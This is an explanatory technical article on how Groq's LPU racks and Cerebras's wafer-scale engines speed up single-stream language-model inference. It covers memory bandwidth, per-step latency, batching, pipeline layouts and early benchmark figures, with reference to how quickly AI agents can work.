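# SRAM-heavy and wafer-scale inference chips and the serial speed of AI agents

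## What limits how fast a language model writes

SRAM-heavy and wafer-scale inference chips are processors built to run trained AI language models at very high speed. The two best-known makers are Groq, whose technology NVIDIA licensed in December 2025, and Cerebras. Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which keep a model's data in separate memory chips beside the processor. Groq and Cerebras keep the data in memory on the processor itself. This memory holds much less, but the processor can read it far faster, so one running copy of a model writes text many times faster. *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), a study from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, puts Cerebras's speeds in the thousands of tokens per second, against about 40 for a large commercial model on its standard tier.

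The speed of a single copy of a model matters most for AI agents, systems in which a model works through a long task by writing, calling tools and reading the results. An agent can rarely start a step before the previous one is done. Serial speed is how fast one copy gets through such sequential steps, and it depends mainly on how fast the model writes.

### One token after another

Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that were fixed during training. The weights are arranged in layers, and a large model may have around 100 layers. To produce one token, the hardware takes a list of numbers that represents the text so far, multiplies it by the weights of the first layer, passes the result to the second layer, and so on to the last, which gives a probability for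 every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and goes back to the first layer.

So the work is sequential across both layers and tokens. Layer 40 needs the output of layer 39, and the model needs the 499th token before it can generate the 500th.

When a user submits a long document, all its tokens are known in advance, so the hardware can process them together in each layer. Engineers call this phase prefill and the phase of writing new tokens decode. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) describe prefill as parallel and often limited by arithmetic, and decode as sequential and limited by memory. The KV cache links the two phases. This stored record of earlier tokens saves the hardware from processing the whole text again for each new token, and in ordinary designs it grows with the length of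 the text.

### Reading the weights

Memory limits decoding speed because, for every token, the processor must fetch each weight it needs and then uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. Fetching the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic.

GPUs hold weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. SRAM is the memory inside the processor, built from the same transistors as its arithmetic units. It takes up far more silicon per bit, so a chip has little of it, but the processor can read it at enormous rates. The time for one token, on either kind of memory, is roughly:

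time per token ≈ (bytes of active weights and KV cache ÷ memory bandwidth) + (number of sequential steps × delay per step)

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The weights that any one token uses are called the active parameters.

A chip running a model with 100 billion active parameters at 4 bits each has to read 50 gigabytes (GB) per token. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU with 288 GB of HBM and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s). Reading 50 GB at that rate takes 2.6 milliseconds, which would allow 384 tokens per second. NVIDIA had first aimed for 22 TB/s, which would allow 440 tokens per second, but memory suppliers had trouble reaching it, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*.

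A long context also slows generation, because the hardware has to read the whole KV cache for every new token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates that Mistral Large 2, which has an ordinary attention design, needs about 360 kilobytes of cache per token of context, or 36 GB at 100,000 tokens. Adding that to the 50 GB of weights in the example would lower the ceiling from 384 tokens per second to about 220. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about a sixth of the size of Mistral's, so long contexts slow it much less.

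Xie and colleagues give a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second for one Cerebras wafer, over a thousand times that of the Rubin GPU. At that bandwidth, reading the same 50 GB of weights from SRAM would take 2.4 millionths of a second, and the formula's memory term alone would allow about 420,000 tokens per second. No machine comes close to that speed. Cerebras's speeds are in the thousands of tokens per second, roughly a hundred times lower, and the other half of the formula accounts for most of the difference.

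### Delays that bandwidth does not remove

Erdil counts four matrix multiplications that must run one after another in each layer of a standard model. Each adds a fixed delay, however little data it handles. A GPU needs about 4 microseconds to launch a kernel, the small program that does one operation. If several GPUs share a layer, each computes part of the answer, and they must add the parts together before any of them can continue. This exchange, called an all-reduce, takes about 6.8 microseconds with NVIDIA's standard communication software, plus time that depends on distance and data volume.

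A model with 100 layers and four steps per layer takes 400 steps per token. The table applies the formula to the 50 GB example, using two round figures for the delay. It assumes a single stream (one running conversation or agent session) with a short context.

| Where the weights are | Time to read 50 GB | Tokens/s with no delays | Tokens/s at 1 µs per step | Tokens/s at 10 µs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
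| HBM of one Rubin GPU | 2.6 ms | 384 | 333 | 151 |
| HBM of eight Rubin GPUs | 0.33 ms | 3,072 | 1,378 | 231 |
| SRAM at 21 PB/s | 0.0024 ms | 420,000 | 2,485 | 250 |

In the last column, SRAM is barely faster than eight ordinary GPUs. Fast memory helps only if the delays are also short. Keeping a whole layer on one piece of silicon also reduces these delays, because partial results don't have to travel between chips.

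Measurements on GPUs show the same effect at a smaller scale. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one stream at a time on four NVIDIA GPUs. On the slowest, the L4, the main test model ran at 81% of the speed that memory bandwidth would permit. On the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth, the figure was 27%. Chen then recorded the sequence of kernels once and replayed it as a block, which removes most of the launch work without changing the kernels. This made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. Launch delay therefore explains some of the H100's shortfall, but not all of it. Even after the change, the H100 took 11.8 milliseconds per token, while its bandwidth would allow less than 5.

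Adding GPUs makes a language model write faster only up to a point, after which each extra GPU slows it down. Twice as many GPUs halve the reading time, but more of them then have to take part in each exchange, and in Erdil's simplified model the delay grows with the square root of their number. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, the calculated optimum is 26 H100s and 234 tokens per second, ignoring cost. Near that optimum, the time per token is proportional to the cube root of the reading time multiplied by the two-thirds power of the delay, so doubling the bandwidth cuts it by about 20% and halving the delay cuts it by about 37%.

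Groq's record in 2024 fits this fairly well. Each of its chips had up to 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.3 TB/s for an H100, but Erdil found that Groq was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using NVIDIA hardware.

Estimates of how much faster GPUs could generate text depend heavily on assumptions about delays. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a modelling study from NVIDIA's research arm, gives 776 tokens per second for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 128 HBM-based chips. Erdil's more detailed model gives at most 122 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on H100s. The chips differ somewhat, but much of the gap comes from the time assumed for the all-reduce, in which chips exchange and combine their results. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds, based on fast experimental links, while Erdil uses the delays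 of existing software. Davies and colleagues conclude that the all-reduce has to take around 1 microsecond, or extra bandwidth is wasted. Even with SRAM or wafer-scale hardware, they expect 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second at long contexts, and they think reaching 10,000 will require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

### Many streams at once

All the speeds so far are per-stream speeds, the tokens per second that one stream receives. Whoever pays for the hardware cares at least as much about throughput, the total tokens per second across all the streams a machine serves, which trades off against per-stream speed.

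The reason lies in arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a processor does for each byte it reads. At 4 bits, a weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per token, so a lone stream gives 4 operations per byte. Rubin can do 35 quadrillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which is about 1,800 for each byte its memory delivers. One stream therefore uses roughly 0.2% of the arithmetic the owner has paid for. (For Cerebras's wafer the balance is below 1 operation per byte, by the calculation of Xie and colleagues, so a single stream can in theory keep its arithmetic units busy.)

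The remedy is batching, in which the processor applies each weight it fetches to the current token of many streams before fetching the next. The number of streams that share a pass is the batch size. In the example, Rubin would spend as long on arithmetic as on reading weights at about 450 streams. Up to that point, extra streams would add no time if weights were the only thing to read.

Batching slows down every stream. Each stream has its own KV cache, and the processor must read all of the caches in every pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, different streams also use different experts, so each pass has to read far more weights. If each token uses one expert in 32, a single stream uses about 3% of the experts in a pass, but by Erdil's formula a batch of 32 streams uses about 64%. The messages between chips also grow with the batch.

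In the model of Davies and colleagues, a lone user of Llama 3 70B with a short context would get about 2,100 tokens per second on 128 chips. If the operator fills the memory with the KV caches of nearly 20,000 streams, total throughput rises to 822,000 tokens per second, but each stream gets only 42. This per-stream speed follows from the modelled chip's 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Reading the full memory once takes 24 milliseconds, which allows about 42 passes per second. The first few added streams slow each user only slightly, with output per watt rising almost thirtyfold as speed per user falls from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second.

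### An early estimate, and the speeds of 2026

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024), a LessWrong post, estimates a language model's speed from the time its matrix multiplications take. Erdil was correcting an old argument that machines must think millions of times faster than people because a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while a synapse fires between 1 and 100 times. On an A100 GPU, any matrix multiplication takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, which is thousands of clock ticks, and one that makes good use of the chip's arithmetic takes about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed 100 layers with two successive multiplications each, so a token takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, and the model writes 50 tokens per second. Erdil offered this as the reason nobody had seen models served much faster.

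The figure of 100 microseconds per multiplication applies only if a provider insists on near-peak use of the hardware. A provider can instead generate tokens faster by using smaller batches and splitting each layer across more chips, which leaves more arithmetic capacity idle. At the post's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens per second. Erdil later reported in a paper that providers using NVIDIA hardware were already reaching about 150 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B in 2024, and 400 with the 8B version.

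Speculative decoding also helped. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It can do this because the drafted tokens are already known, as in prefill. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that one. The rejection rule ensures that the text has exactly the same statistics as if the large model had written it alone. If 80% of drafted tokens pass, a draft of four yields about three tokens for one pass over the large model's weights. Erdil estimates that in realistic conditions this can halve the time per token at the same cost.

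Even so, large frontier models on their standard tiers still run close to the old estimate. Xie and colleagues measured about 40 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For the later Claude Opus 5, DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 52.8, with a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times that speed. Models with fewer active parameters are faster. The same outlet's *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* lists 78.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters. Providers do not publish their batch sizes, but 40 to 55 tokens per second is about what one would expect from GPUs serving many streams at once, and well below what the same GPUs could deliver to a single stream. At those rates, an agent needs 30 to 42 minutes just to write 100,000 tokens in sequence.

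## How Groq's chips keep a model in on-chip memory

Groq calls its processor an LPU, for language processing unit. The current version, the LP30 or Groq 3 LPU, has no HBM at all. NVIDIA lists it with 500 MB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, so it can read everything it holds in 3.3 microseconds. A Rubin GPU has 576 times as much memory, but its 19.2 TB/s is only about an eighth of the LPU's bandwidth, and it needs 15 milliseconds to read everything it holds. (At the 22 TB/s that NVIDIA first aimed for, the figures would be about a seventh and 13 milliseconds.)

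A large model does not fit in 500 MB, so its weights must be spread across many chips. That would normally be a poor choice, because every exchange between chips takes time. Groq plans the whole computation in advance, including every transfer between chips, so that no chip has to request data or wait for a free link.

### From the first chip to the LP30

Groq's first chip, whose design it published in 2020, had about 230 MB of SRAM. Groq built the chip for image-recognition networks and later adapted it to language models, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026). When Groq served Llama 3 70B in 2024, the weights alone would have filled just over 300 of these chips at one byte per weight. A single Rubin GPU could hold four copies of those weights.

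In *Nvidia*, another SemiAnalysis study, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report that Groq's second chip never shipped because its chip-to-chip links could not reach their advertised speed. NVIDIA's engineers had no part in designing the third, the LP30, which Samsung manufactures. The LP30 does 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or 8 for each byte its memory delivers. A single stream needs 2 operations per byte at that precision, so it can use about a quarter of the chip's arithmetic capacity, compared with roughly 0.2% in the earlier Rubin example.

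In December 2025 NVIDIA made a deal with Groq for a reported $20 billion. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) says that NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology non-exclusively and hired members of its team, including the founders. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross and its president Sunny Madra moved to NVIDIA. Patel and colleagues say that most of the team did too, and that NVIDIA got nearly everything an acquisition would have brought, without the antitrust review that would probably have blocked one. Groq continues as a separate cloud company and plans to run the new hardware itself.

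NVIDIA sells the LP30 in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX. The rack's 256 chips have a combined 128 GB of SRAM with 40 PB/s of bandwidth, and the rack also has 12 TB of ordinary, much slower memory. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that the rack entered full production on August 24, 2026. The chips sit in trays of 16. Each chip links directly to the other 15 in its tray and to one chip in each of the other 15 trays, so data can travel between any two chips in the rack in at most two hops.

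### Inside one chip

An ordinary multicore processor is a grid of similar cores, each of which fetches instructions, does arithmetic and reads and writes memory. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes how Groq's engineers separated these functions into vertical strips called slices. Some slices contain only memory, some contain only matrix multipliers, and others do simple arithmetic on lists of numbers or rearrange them. Data move horizontally across the slices while instructions move vertically through them, and the paper compares the result to an assembly line.

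When the chip adds two lists of numbers, X and Y, two memory slices put the lists onto streams that flow across the chip. (These streams are wires and registers, not the users' streams discussed elsewhere.) An arithmetic slice further along picks up both lists as they pass, adds them and puts the sum on a third stream, and a memory slice stores it. If another operation comes next, the sum can flow straight into the slice that performs it, without being stored in memory first.

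This works only if the instruction to add reaches the slice in the same clock cycle as the numbers. The compiler, the software that translates a model into machine instructions, arranges this timing before the program starts. It calculates where all the data will be in every cycle and inserts idle instructions before any operation that would otherwise come too early.

The calculation is possible only if each operation always takes the same time, so Groq's engineers left out the parts of a normal processor that react to events. One is the cache, a small memory that the hardware fills with data the program is likely to need. A read is fast if the data is there and slow if it isn't. Another is the arbiter, a circuit that determines which of two competing requests goes first. The remaining logic for issuing instructions takes up less than 3% of the chip.

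The first chip could move about 400,000 weights from memory into its four matrix units in under 40 clock cycles, or 44 nanoseconds. In an early test, it classified images one at a time, taking less than 49 microseconds for each. Abts and colleagues reported that this was four times the speed of other accelerators at the time. Generating a single stream of text also requires processing one item at a time.

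### Hundreds of chips on one schedule

*A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) extended the scheme to many chips. Suppose a compiler has divided a model among 256 LP30s, in 16 groups of 16, with successive layers on successive groups. The list of numbers that represents the newest token arrives at the first group. Each chip there holds a share of the first layer's weights and multiplies the list by them to get part of the result. The 16 chips combine their parts in an all-reduce. After finishing its layers, the group passes the resulting list to the next group, and so on to the last. The next token then starts at the first group.

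Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on successive chips, while tensor parallelism splits one layer among several chips. Pipeline parallelism alone needs little communication, but only one chip at a time works on a given token. If all 256 chips were full and took turns, reading the weights would take 256 × 3.3 microseconds, or 0.85 milliseconds, which would limit a stream to about 1,200 tokens per second before any delay for transfers. Splitting each layer among 16 chips lets them read at once, which cuts the reading time to 53 microseconds. But those 16 chips must then exchange data several times in every layer, so it becomes important to minimise the delay per exchange.

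In Groq's network, each chip both processes and routes data, so there are no separate switches. Data travels in pieces of 320 bytes, the same unit that the slices work on. In a conventional network, a processor requests data from the processor that holds it, which looks it up and replies. Groq's network needs no such requests because the compiler has already fixed the cycles in which each piece leaves and arrives. The compiler also schedules the links so that two pieces never need the same one at once. The network therefore has almost no queues, and the extra information sent with each piece adds only 2.5% to its size.

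Each chip has its own clock, though, and the clocks drift apart. To correct for this, neighbouring chips continually exchange counter values, and one of each pair adjusts its counter towards the other's. At the start of a program, every chip waits for its counter to roll over. The compiler also schedules short pauses in long runs, and each chip lengthens or shortens its pause by the amount its clock has drifted. Groq's engineers measured the delay on the links within an eight-chip unit 100,000 times and found a standard deviation of about 3 clock cycles.

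Transmission errors are harder to fit into a fixed timetable because resending damaged data, as most networks do, would make it arrive late and disrupt everything scheduled after it. Groq's links carry extra bits that let the receiver repair small errors. If the damage is too great, the system has to run the whole inference again. Each rack in the 2022 design also had a spare eight-chip unit to replace a faulty unit.

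Abts and colleagues tested the timing by running BERT-Large, an older language model, 24,240 times on four chips. 99% of the runs finished within 1,225 microseconds, and none took more than 1,300. The compiler's advance estimate was within 2% of the measured time in most cases. The variation came from moving input and output between the chips and the host computer, which the schedule does not cover.

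### Why a schedule shortens each step

NVIDIA divides the time for any transfer between chips into two parts. The first is the wait before any data arrive, while the network chooses a link, gets both ends ready and settles conflicts. The second is the time spent moving the data, which depends on their size. With large batches, moving the data takes most of the time. A single stream sends such small messages that nearly all the time goes on the wait, which scheduling reduces.

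On Groq's first network, sending 320 bytes over a link took about 26 nanoseconds, while a full hop took 722 nanoseconds. Data could cross a system of 256 chips in at most three hops, from which Abts and colleagues calculated that an all-reduce among all the chips would take 2.2 microseconds. Erdil's figure for GPUs with NVIDIA's standard software was 6.8 microseconds. For a model with 100 layers and two all-reduces per layer, the total is 0.43 milliseconds per token on Groq's network and 1.36 milliseconds on the GPUs. The GPUs also take about 4 microseconds to launch each kernel. Groq's chips avoid most of that delay because the compiler has turned each chip's whole share of the model into one program.

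GPU makers can shorten these delays too. With the fast experimental links that Davies and colleagues assumed, an all-reduce on GPUs would take less time than Groq's 2022 figure.

Groq's own measurements confirm that the benefit depends on message size. In an all-reduce among eight chips, Groq's system beat eight A100 GPUs on small messages, even though the A100s had more link bandwidth. On large messages, it did no better than the A100s after the engineers adjusted for the difference in bandwidth.

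The LP30's compiler also overlaps calculation with communication. A matrix multiplication produces its result a few columns at a time, and the chip can send each finished 320-byte piece while it calculates the next. According to NVIDIA, this helps most with the small messages that a single stream generates.

All of this requires predictable traffic. Traffic in an ordinary model is mostly predictable because every token passes through the same weights in the same order. But the KV cache grows with each token, and in a mixture-of-experts model nobody can tell in advance which experts a token will use. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a report from the Hot Chips conference, mentions the need to fit such changing workloads into a fixed schedule. The simplest way to avoid part of the problem is to give the less predictable work to a GPU.

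### Sharing the work with Rubin GPUs

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part reads the KV cache to relate the current token to earlier ones. The feed-forward part then processes the current token separately from the others, using only fixed weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts make up the feed-forward part and contain most of the model's weights.

For very large models, NVIDIA pairs LPX racks with its NVL72 racks, which have 72 Rubin GPUs each. According to NVIDIA, the GPUs do all of prefill and store the KV cache, which is never sent to the LPUs. During decode, the GPUs compute the attention part of each layer and send the result, a list of numbers for the current token, to the LPUs. The LPUs run the layer's feed-forward network (FFN) and send back another list, and the GPUs begin the next layer. Engineers call this attention–FFN disaggregation.

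Patel and colleagues attribute this split to differences in how the layers use memory and respond to batching. Attention needs a lot of memory for the KV caches, and batching barely improves a GPU's efficiency at it. Feed-forward layers need no record of earlier tokens and gain much more from batching. Moving the feed-forward layers to the LPUs also frees HBM on the GPUs for more KV caches, so the system can serve more streams at once and each expert receives more tokens per pass.

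At 1,000 tokens per second, a model with 100 layers has 10 microseconds per layer for attention, sending data to the LPUs, the feed-forward part and sending the results back. A single kernel launch on a GPU would take 4 of those 10 microseconds. The system has more time per layer if it accepts several tokens per pass through speculative decoding, or if only some layers use full attention, since NVIDIA says data cross once per full-attention layer.

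The LPUs follow their common schedule, while the GPUs' operations don't finish at fixed times. NVIDIA has put FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, between the two systems to convert Groq's link format to Ethernet and buffer the data. To keep both kinds of chip busy, the software splits the streams into small groups, so that the GPUs do attention for one group while the LPUs do the feed-forward part for another. This improves throughput but does not shorten the path of any one token, which still has to make every trip between the GPUs and LPUs.

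NVIDIA describes two other ways to combine the racks, and they need far less communication.

| Arrangement | Rubin GPUs | LPUs | What crosses between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prefill and decode | Prefill | All of decode, with the KV cache | The KV cache, once per turn |
| Attention–FFN disaggregation | Prefill, KV cache and attention | Feed-forward layers | Intermediate results, for every token, once per full-attention layer |
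| Speculative decoding | The large model, which checks the drafts | A small draft model | Draft tokens and the positions of rejected ones |

In the first arrangement, a token never leaves the LPUs, so this should be the fastest of the three. But the SRAM must hold all the weights and every stream's KV cache, unless the operator moves some of the cache to the rack's slower memory. In the speculative arrangement, the LPUs speed up only the draft. Patel and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding usually yields 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass over the large model, and those passes still run at GPU speed.

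### The Gemma test of August 2026

The first independent measurement of an LPX system came from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in August 2026. The test used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all 31 billion of its parameters for every token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the system generated a median of 3,431 tokens per second. The next system in the comparison, from Cerebras, generated 882 tokens per second, according to Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026).

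The test conditions favoured NVIDIA. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that NVIDIA's figure came from a private, pre-release endpoint measured on August 21, while its rivals' figures came from live public services. A public service normally divides its hardware among many customers, and its operator chooses a batch size that makes money. NVIDIA could set up its system for speed alone. The fourfold lead is therefore little evidence of how the two companies' chips would compare under equal conditions.

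The 3,431 tokens per second are still a real measurement of what one stream can get, and the speed hardly depended on context length. Artificial Analysis measured 3,382 tokens per second at 10,000 tokens of context, slightly less than at 100,000, whereas GPUs slow down with long contexts. NVIDIA expects the speed to hold for contexts of several hundred thousand tokens but has not published a test of that. In NVIDIA's own test on coding problems, the same model ran at a median of 4,767 tokens per second. At 3,431 tokens per second, an agent could write 100,000 tokens in 29 seconds, compared with 30 to 42 minutes at the standard speeds of current frontier models.

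Each token took about 290 microseconds on average. NVIDIA has not said how many chips shared each layer, but even with only 16 chips and two bytes per weight, reading all the weights would have taken about 26 microseconds. The cache cannot account for much of the rest, given the result at 10,000 tokens. So delays between successive steps probably still take up most of the time, even on hardware designed to minimise them.

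ServeTheHome gives a total of 11,000 tokens per second for a rack running this model. That is enough for about three streams at the tested speed.

The Gemma 4 31B result doesn't show how fast a frontier model would run. Gemma needs 31 GB at one byte per weight, or 62 GB at two, and fits in a single rack with room for the KV cache. A trillion-parameter model would need several racks for its weights alone, or would have to split the work with GPUs, sending every token back and forth between the machines dozens of times. The Gemma result offers no evidence of how fast that exchange is. NVIDIA's speed curve for a 2-trillion-parameter model on the combined racks is a projection based on a scaled-up version of the open model GPT-OSS 120B. Its executives have spoken of about 500 tokens per second per user for a trillion-parameter model, roughly a seventh of the Gemma speed. As of early December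 2026, there appears to be no public measurement of a model that size on LPX hardware. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* also describes the range of models and the integration with Rubin at production scale as the larger test still to come.

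## How Cerebras runs a model on whole wafers

Groq spreads a model over hundreds of small chips and schedules the traffic between them, whereas Cerebras makes its chip so large that most of the traffic stays on it. The third-generation Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE-3) is a square of silicon 21.5 centimetres on each side, with 57 times the area of an NVIDIA H100. But one wafer holds only 44 GB of memory, so a large model needs many wafers. The links between wafers are far slower than the wiring within each one, so Cerebras lays out each model so that very little data passes between them.

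### Joining 84 fields into one processor

Chipmakers print circuits onto a silicon wafer one rectangular field at a time, because their equipment can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once. They leave narrow strips called scribe lines between the fields and later cut the wafer along them into separate chips. To make the WSE-3, TSMC prints the same pattern 84 times in a 12 by 7 grid, adds wires across the scribe lines and leaves the grid in one piece.

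*Wafer-Scale AI* (Lie, 2024), by Cerebras's chief technology officer, describes each field as a mesh of about 10,700 small cores, each with its own arithmetic units and 48 kilobytes of SRAM. The mesh continues across the scribe lines at full speed, so software can treat the whole wafer as one grid. The wires between neighbouring fields are less than a millimetre long, and Lie estimates that moving a bit over them takes about a hundredth of the energy of moving it over a link between GPUs.

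These small memories add up to the 44 GB of SRAM and take up about half of the silicon. All the cores can read at once, at a combined 21 PB/s. At that rate, each core reads everything it holds in about 2 microseconds, compared with 3.3 microseconds for an LP30.

Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOPS for the WSE-3, or 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. Xie and colleagues point out that Cerebras assumes 8:1 sparsity in this figure, meaning that seven out of every eight multiplications involve a zero and the cores skip them. Ordinary language models contain far fewer zeros. Without the assumption, the WSE-3 does about 15.6 PFLOPS, less than half of what a single Rubin GPU does with 4-bit numbers. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ. Still, the wafer clearly has little arithmetic capacity for its size, although a single stream doesn't need much.

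### Working around defects

Every wafer leaves the factory with some defects. According to Xie and colleagues, well under half of the chips close to the maximum field size typically pass testing. If each field had a 50% chance of being flawless, the chance that all 84 fields in a wafer-sized chip were flawless would be about 1 in 20 trillion trillion. A wafer-sized chip is therefore practical only if it still works with broken parts.

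GPU makers also switch off faulty parts of their chips, but those parts are fairly large. One WSE-3 core covers about 0.05 square millimetres, so a typical defect disables very little silicon. Cerebras uses 900,000 of the wafer's 970,000 cores. That makes 93% of the silicon active, a higher share than in the leading GPU, according to Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance*.

The mesh also has spare connections, which carry data around the faulty cores. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras orders a custom set of masks, the templates used in printing, for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers, so that the wiring avoids those cores. The extra masks are expensive, but nearly every wafer is usable.

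A finished wafer draws about 25 kilowatts. Silicon and circuit boards expand at different rates as they heat up, and across the wafer's width of 21.5 centimetres the difference would crack an ordinary chip package. Cerebras had to develop its own cold plate, connector and assembly tools. It calls the computer built around one WSE-3 the CS-3.

### The slow links off the wafer

Twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet links carry data to and from a WSE-3 at a total of about 150 GB/s. A GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which preceded Rubin, can exchange data with other GPUs at 900 GB/s. An LP30 has about 1.2 TB/s, although it is much smaller than a WSE-3. At 150 GB/s, refilling a wafer's memory would take 0.3 seconds, roughly 140,000 times as long as the cores need to read it.

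This is hard to fix because all the fields on the wafer must have the same layout for the wires across the scribe lines to meet properly. Any link circuit that Cerebras adds to one field therefore appears in all 84. Circuits that drive fast external links are useful only at the edge of the wafer, and in a 12-by-7 grid, 50 of the fields have no outside edge, so their link circuits would be wasted.

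They would also leave holes in the mesh that data crossing the wafer would have to go around. Each circuit takes up 1 to 3 square millimetres, plus a margin to protect neighbouring logic from interference. Cerebras could in theory print a different pattern along the perimeter, but the factory would have to swap masks partway through a wafer. Xie and colleagues consider that unworkable because it would put the wiring between fields at risk.

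Cerebras and the optics company Ranovus are working on another way to move data off the wafer. They would bond a second wafer on top of the first, and it would send data from its surface as light. Optical parts are sensitive to temperature, and these would sit directly against a very hot wafer. Cerebras says it wants the extra bandwidth for scientific computing and that language models don't need it. For the models it serves today, that claim depends on keeping nearly everything except activations on the wafer.

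### Why activations can cross and weights cannot

Activations are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activations for one token are a list of 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Sending them at 150 GB/s takes about 0.1 microseconds. Sending the weights of one layer, which total 1.75 GB, would take 12 milliseconds at the same speed. If the weights of all 80 layers had to be sent for every token, the model would generate about one token per second.

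The weights therefore have to stay where they are. Cerebras could divide each layer among several wafers, as Groq and GPU operators divide layers among chips, but the wafers would have to combine their partial results at least twice per layer. With two exchanges per layer, an 80-layer model would need 160 per token, which would take about 0.8 milliseconds at the CS-3's delay of about 5 microseconds each. The traffic would also grow with every added stream.

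Pipeline parallelism gives each wafer its own run of successive layers, so it needs only one crossing per wafer. Xie and colleagues call it the only real option for models that do not fit on one WSE-3. GPU operators usually spread one layer over several chips, whereas Cerebras gives a layer part of a chip or, at most, a whole one.

This also suits mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2.6, an open trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts in a typical layer, and each token goes through nine of them. In a GPU rack, the chosen experts may be on many GPUs. Cerebras puts all the experts of a layer on the same wafer, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), so the traffic between them stays on the mesh. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) gives a bandwidth of 53.5 PB/s for the mesh of its newest wafer,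 over 200 times that of the links in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs.

### One token's path

Lie's talk shows the layout for Llama 3.1 70B. The weights take up 140 GB and four wafers together hold 176 GB, so the model is split across four wafers, with 20 of its 80 layers on each. Each layer has its own region of cores, which store that layer's weights and its part of the KV cache.

The first region multiplies the incoming activations by the weights of layer 1 and passes the result to the region beside it, which holds layer 2. This transfer takes almost no time because successive layers are next to each other. After layer 20, the result leaves the wafer through a module that converts it to Ethernet format, and it reaches the second wafer less than 5 microseconds later. It moves to the third wafer after layer 40 and to the fourth after layer 60. After layer 80, the system picks the token and returns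 it to the first wafer to begin computing the next one.

The four crossings take up to 20 microseconds per token. When Cerebras opened its inference service in August 2024, this model ran at 450 tokens per second, or 2.2 milliseconds per token, so the crossings took less than 1% of that time.

Reading the weights did not take long either, although one stream cannot use the full 21 PB/s, because that is the total for all the cores and a token is in only one region of the pipeline at a time. A region of this size reads its layer in about 1.7 microseconds, so reading all 80 layers takes about 0.13 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about as long and can largely overlap with the reading. About 2 milliseconds remain, or 25 microseconds per layer. Most of that probably went on delays inside the regions, where cores have to distribute the activations, add up partial results and wait for one step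 to finish before starting the next. The wafer, like the GPUs and LPUs, was limited mainly by delays rather than memory bandwidth.

### Filling the idle stages

A single stream would leave 79 of those 80 regions idle at any moment, so Cerebras fills them with other streams. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) compares the pipeline to an assembly line, with each stage working on a token from a different stream at the same time. In production, Cerebras divides the model into many more stages than the model has layers.

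Extra streams on a GPU join the same pass and slow each other down, but in the wafer pipeline they use cores that would otherwise be idle. In principle, every stream therefore keeps its full speed until all the stages are busy. After that, the operator can send a small group of streams, called a micro-batch, through each stage together. The number of streams in progress is then roughly the number of stages times the size of the micro-batch. Larger micro-batches raise throughput but slow each stream, as larger batches do on a GPU.

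Idle stages also speed up prefill. A prompt's second token can enter the pipeline before the first has left it, so one long prompt can occupy many stages at once. It finishes prefill sooner when few other streams are using those stages.

The number of streams depends on memory, because each stream needs its own KV cache in the same SRAM that holds the weights. A pipeline with more stages also needs more streams to stay busy. Xie and colleagues see a contradiction here, since a wafer is meant to run very fast with few streams. Every CS-3 comes with a server that has 6 TB of ordinary memory for KV caches. At 150 GB/s, moving a large cache onto the wafer takes several milliseconds or more, which is acceptable once at the start of a turn but far too slow for every token.

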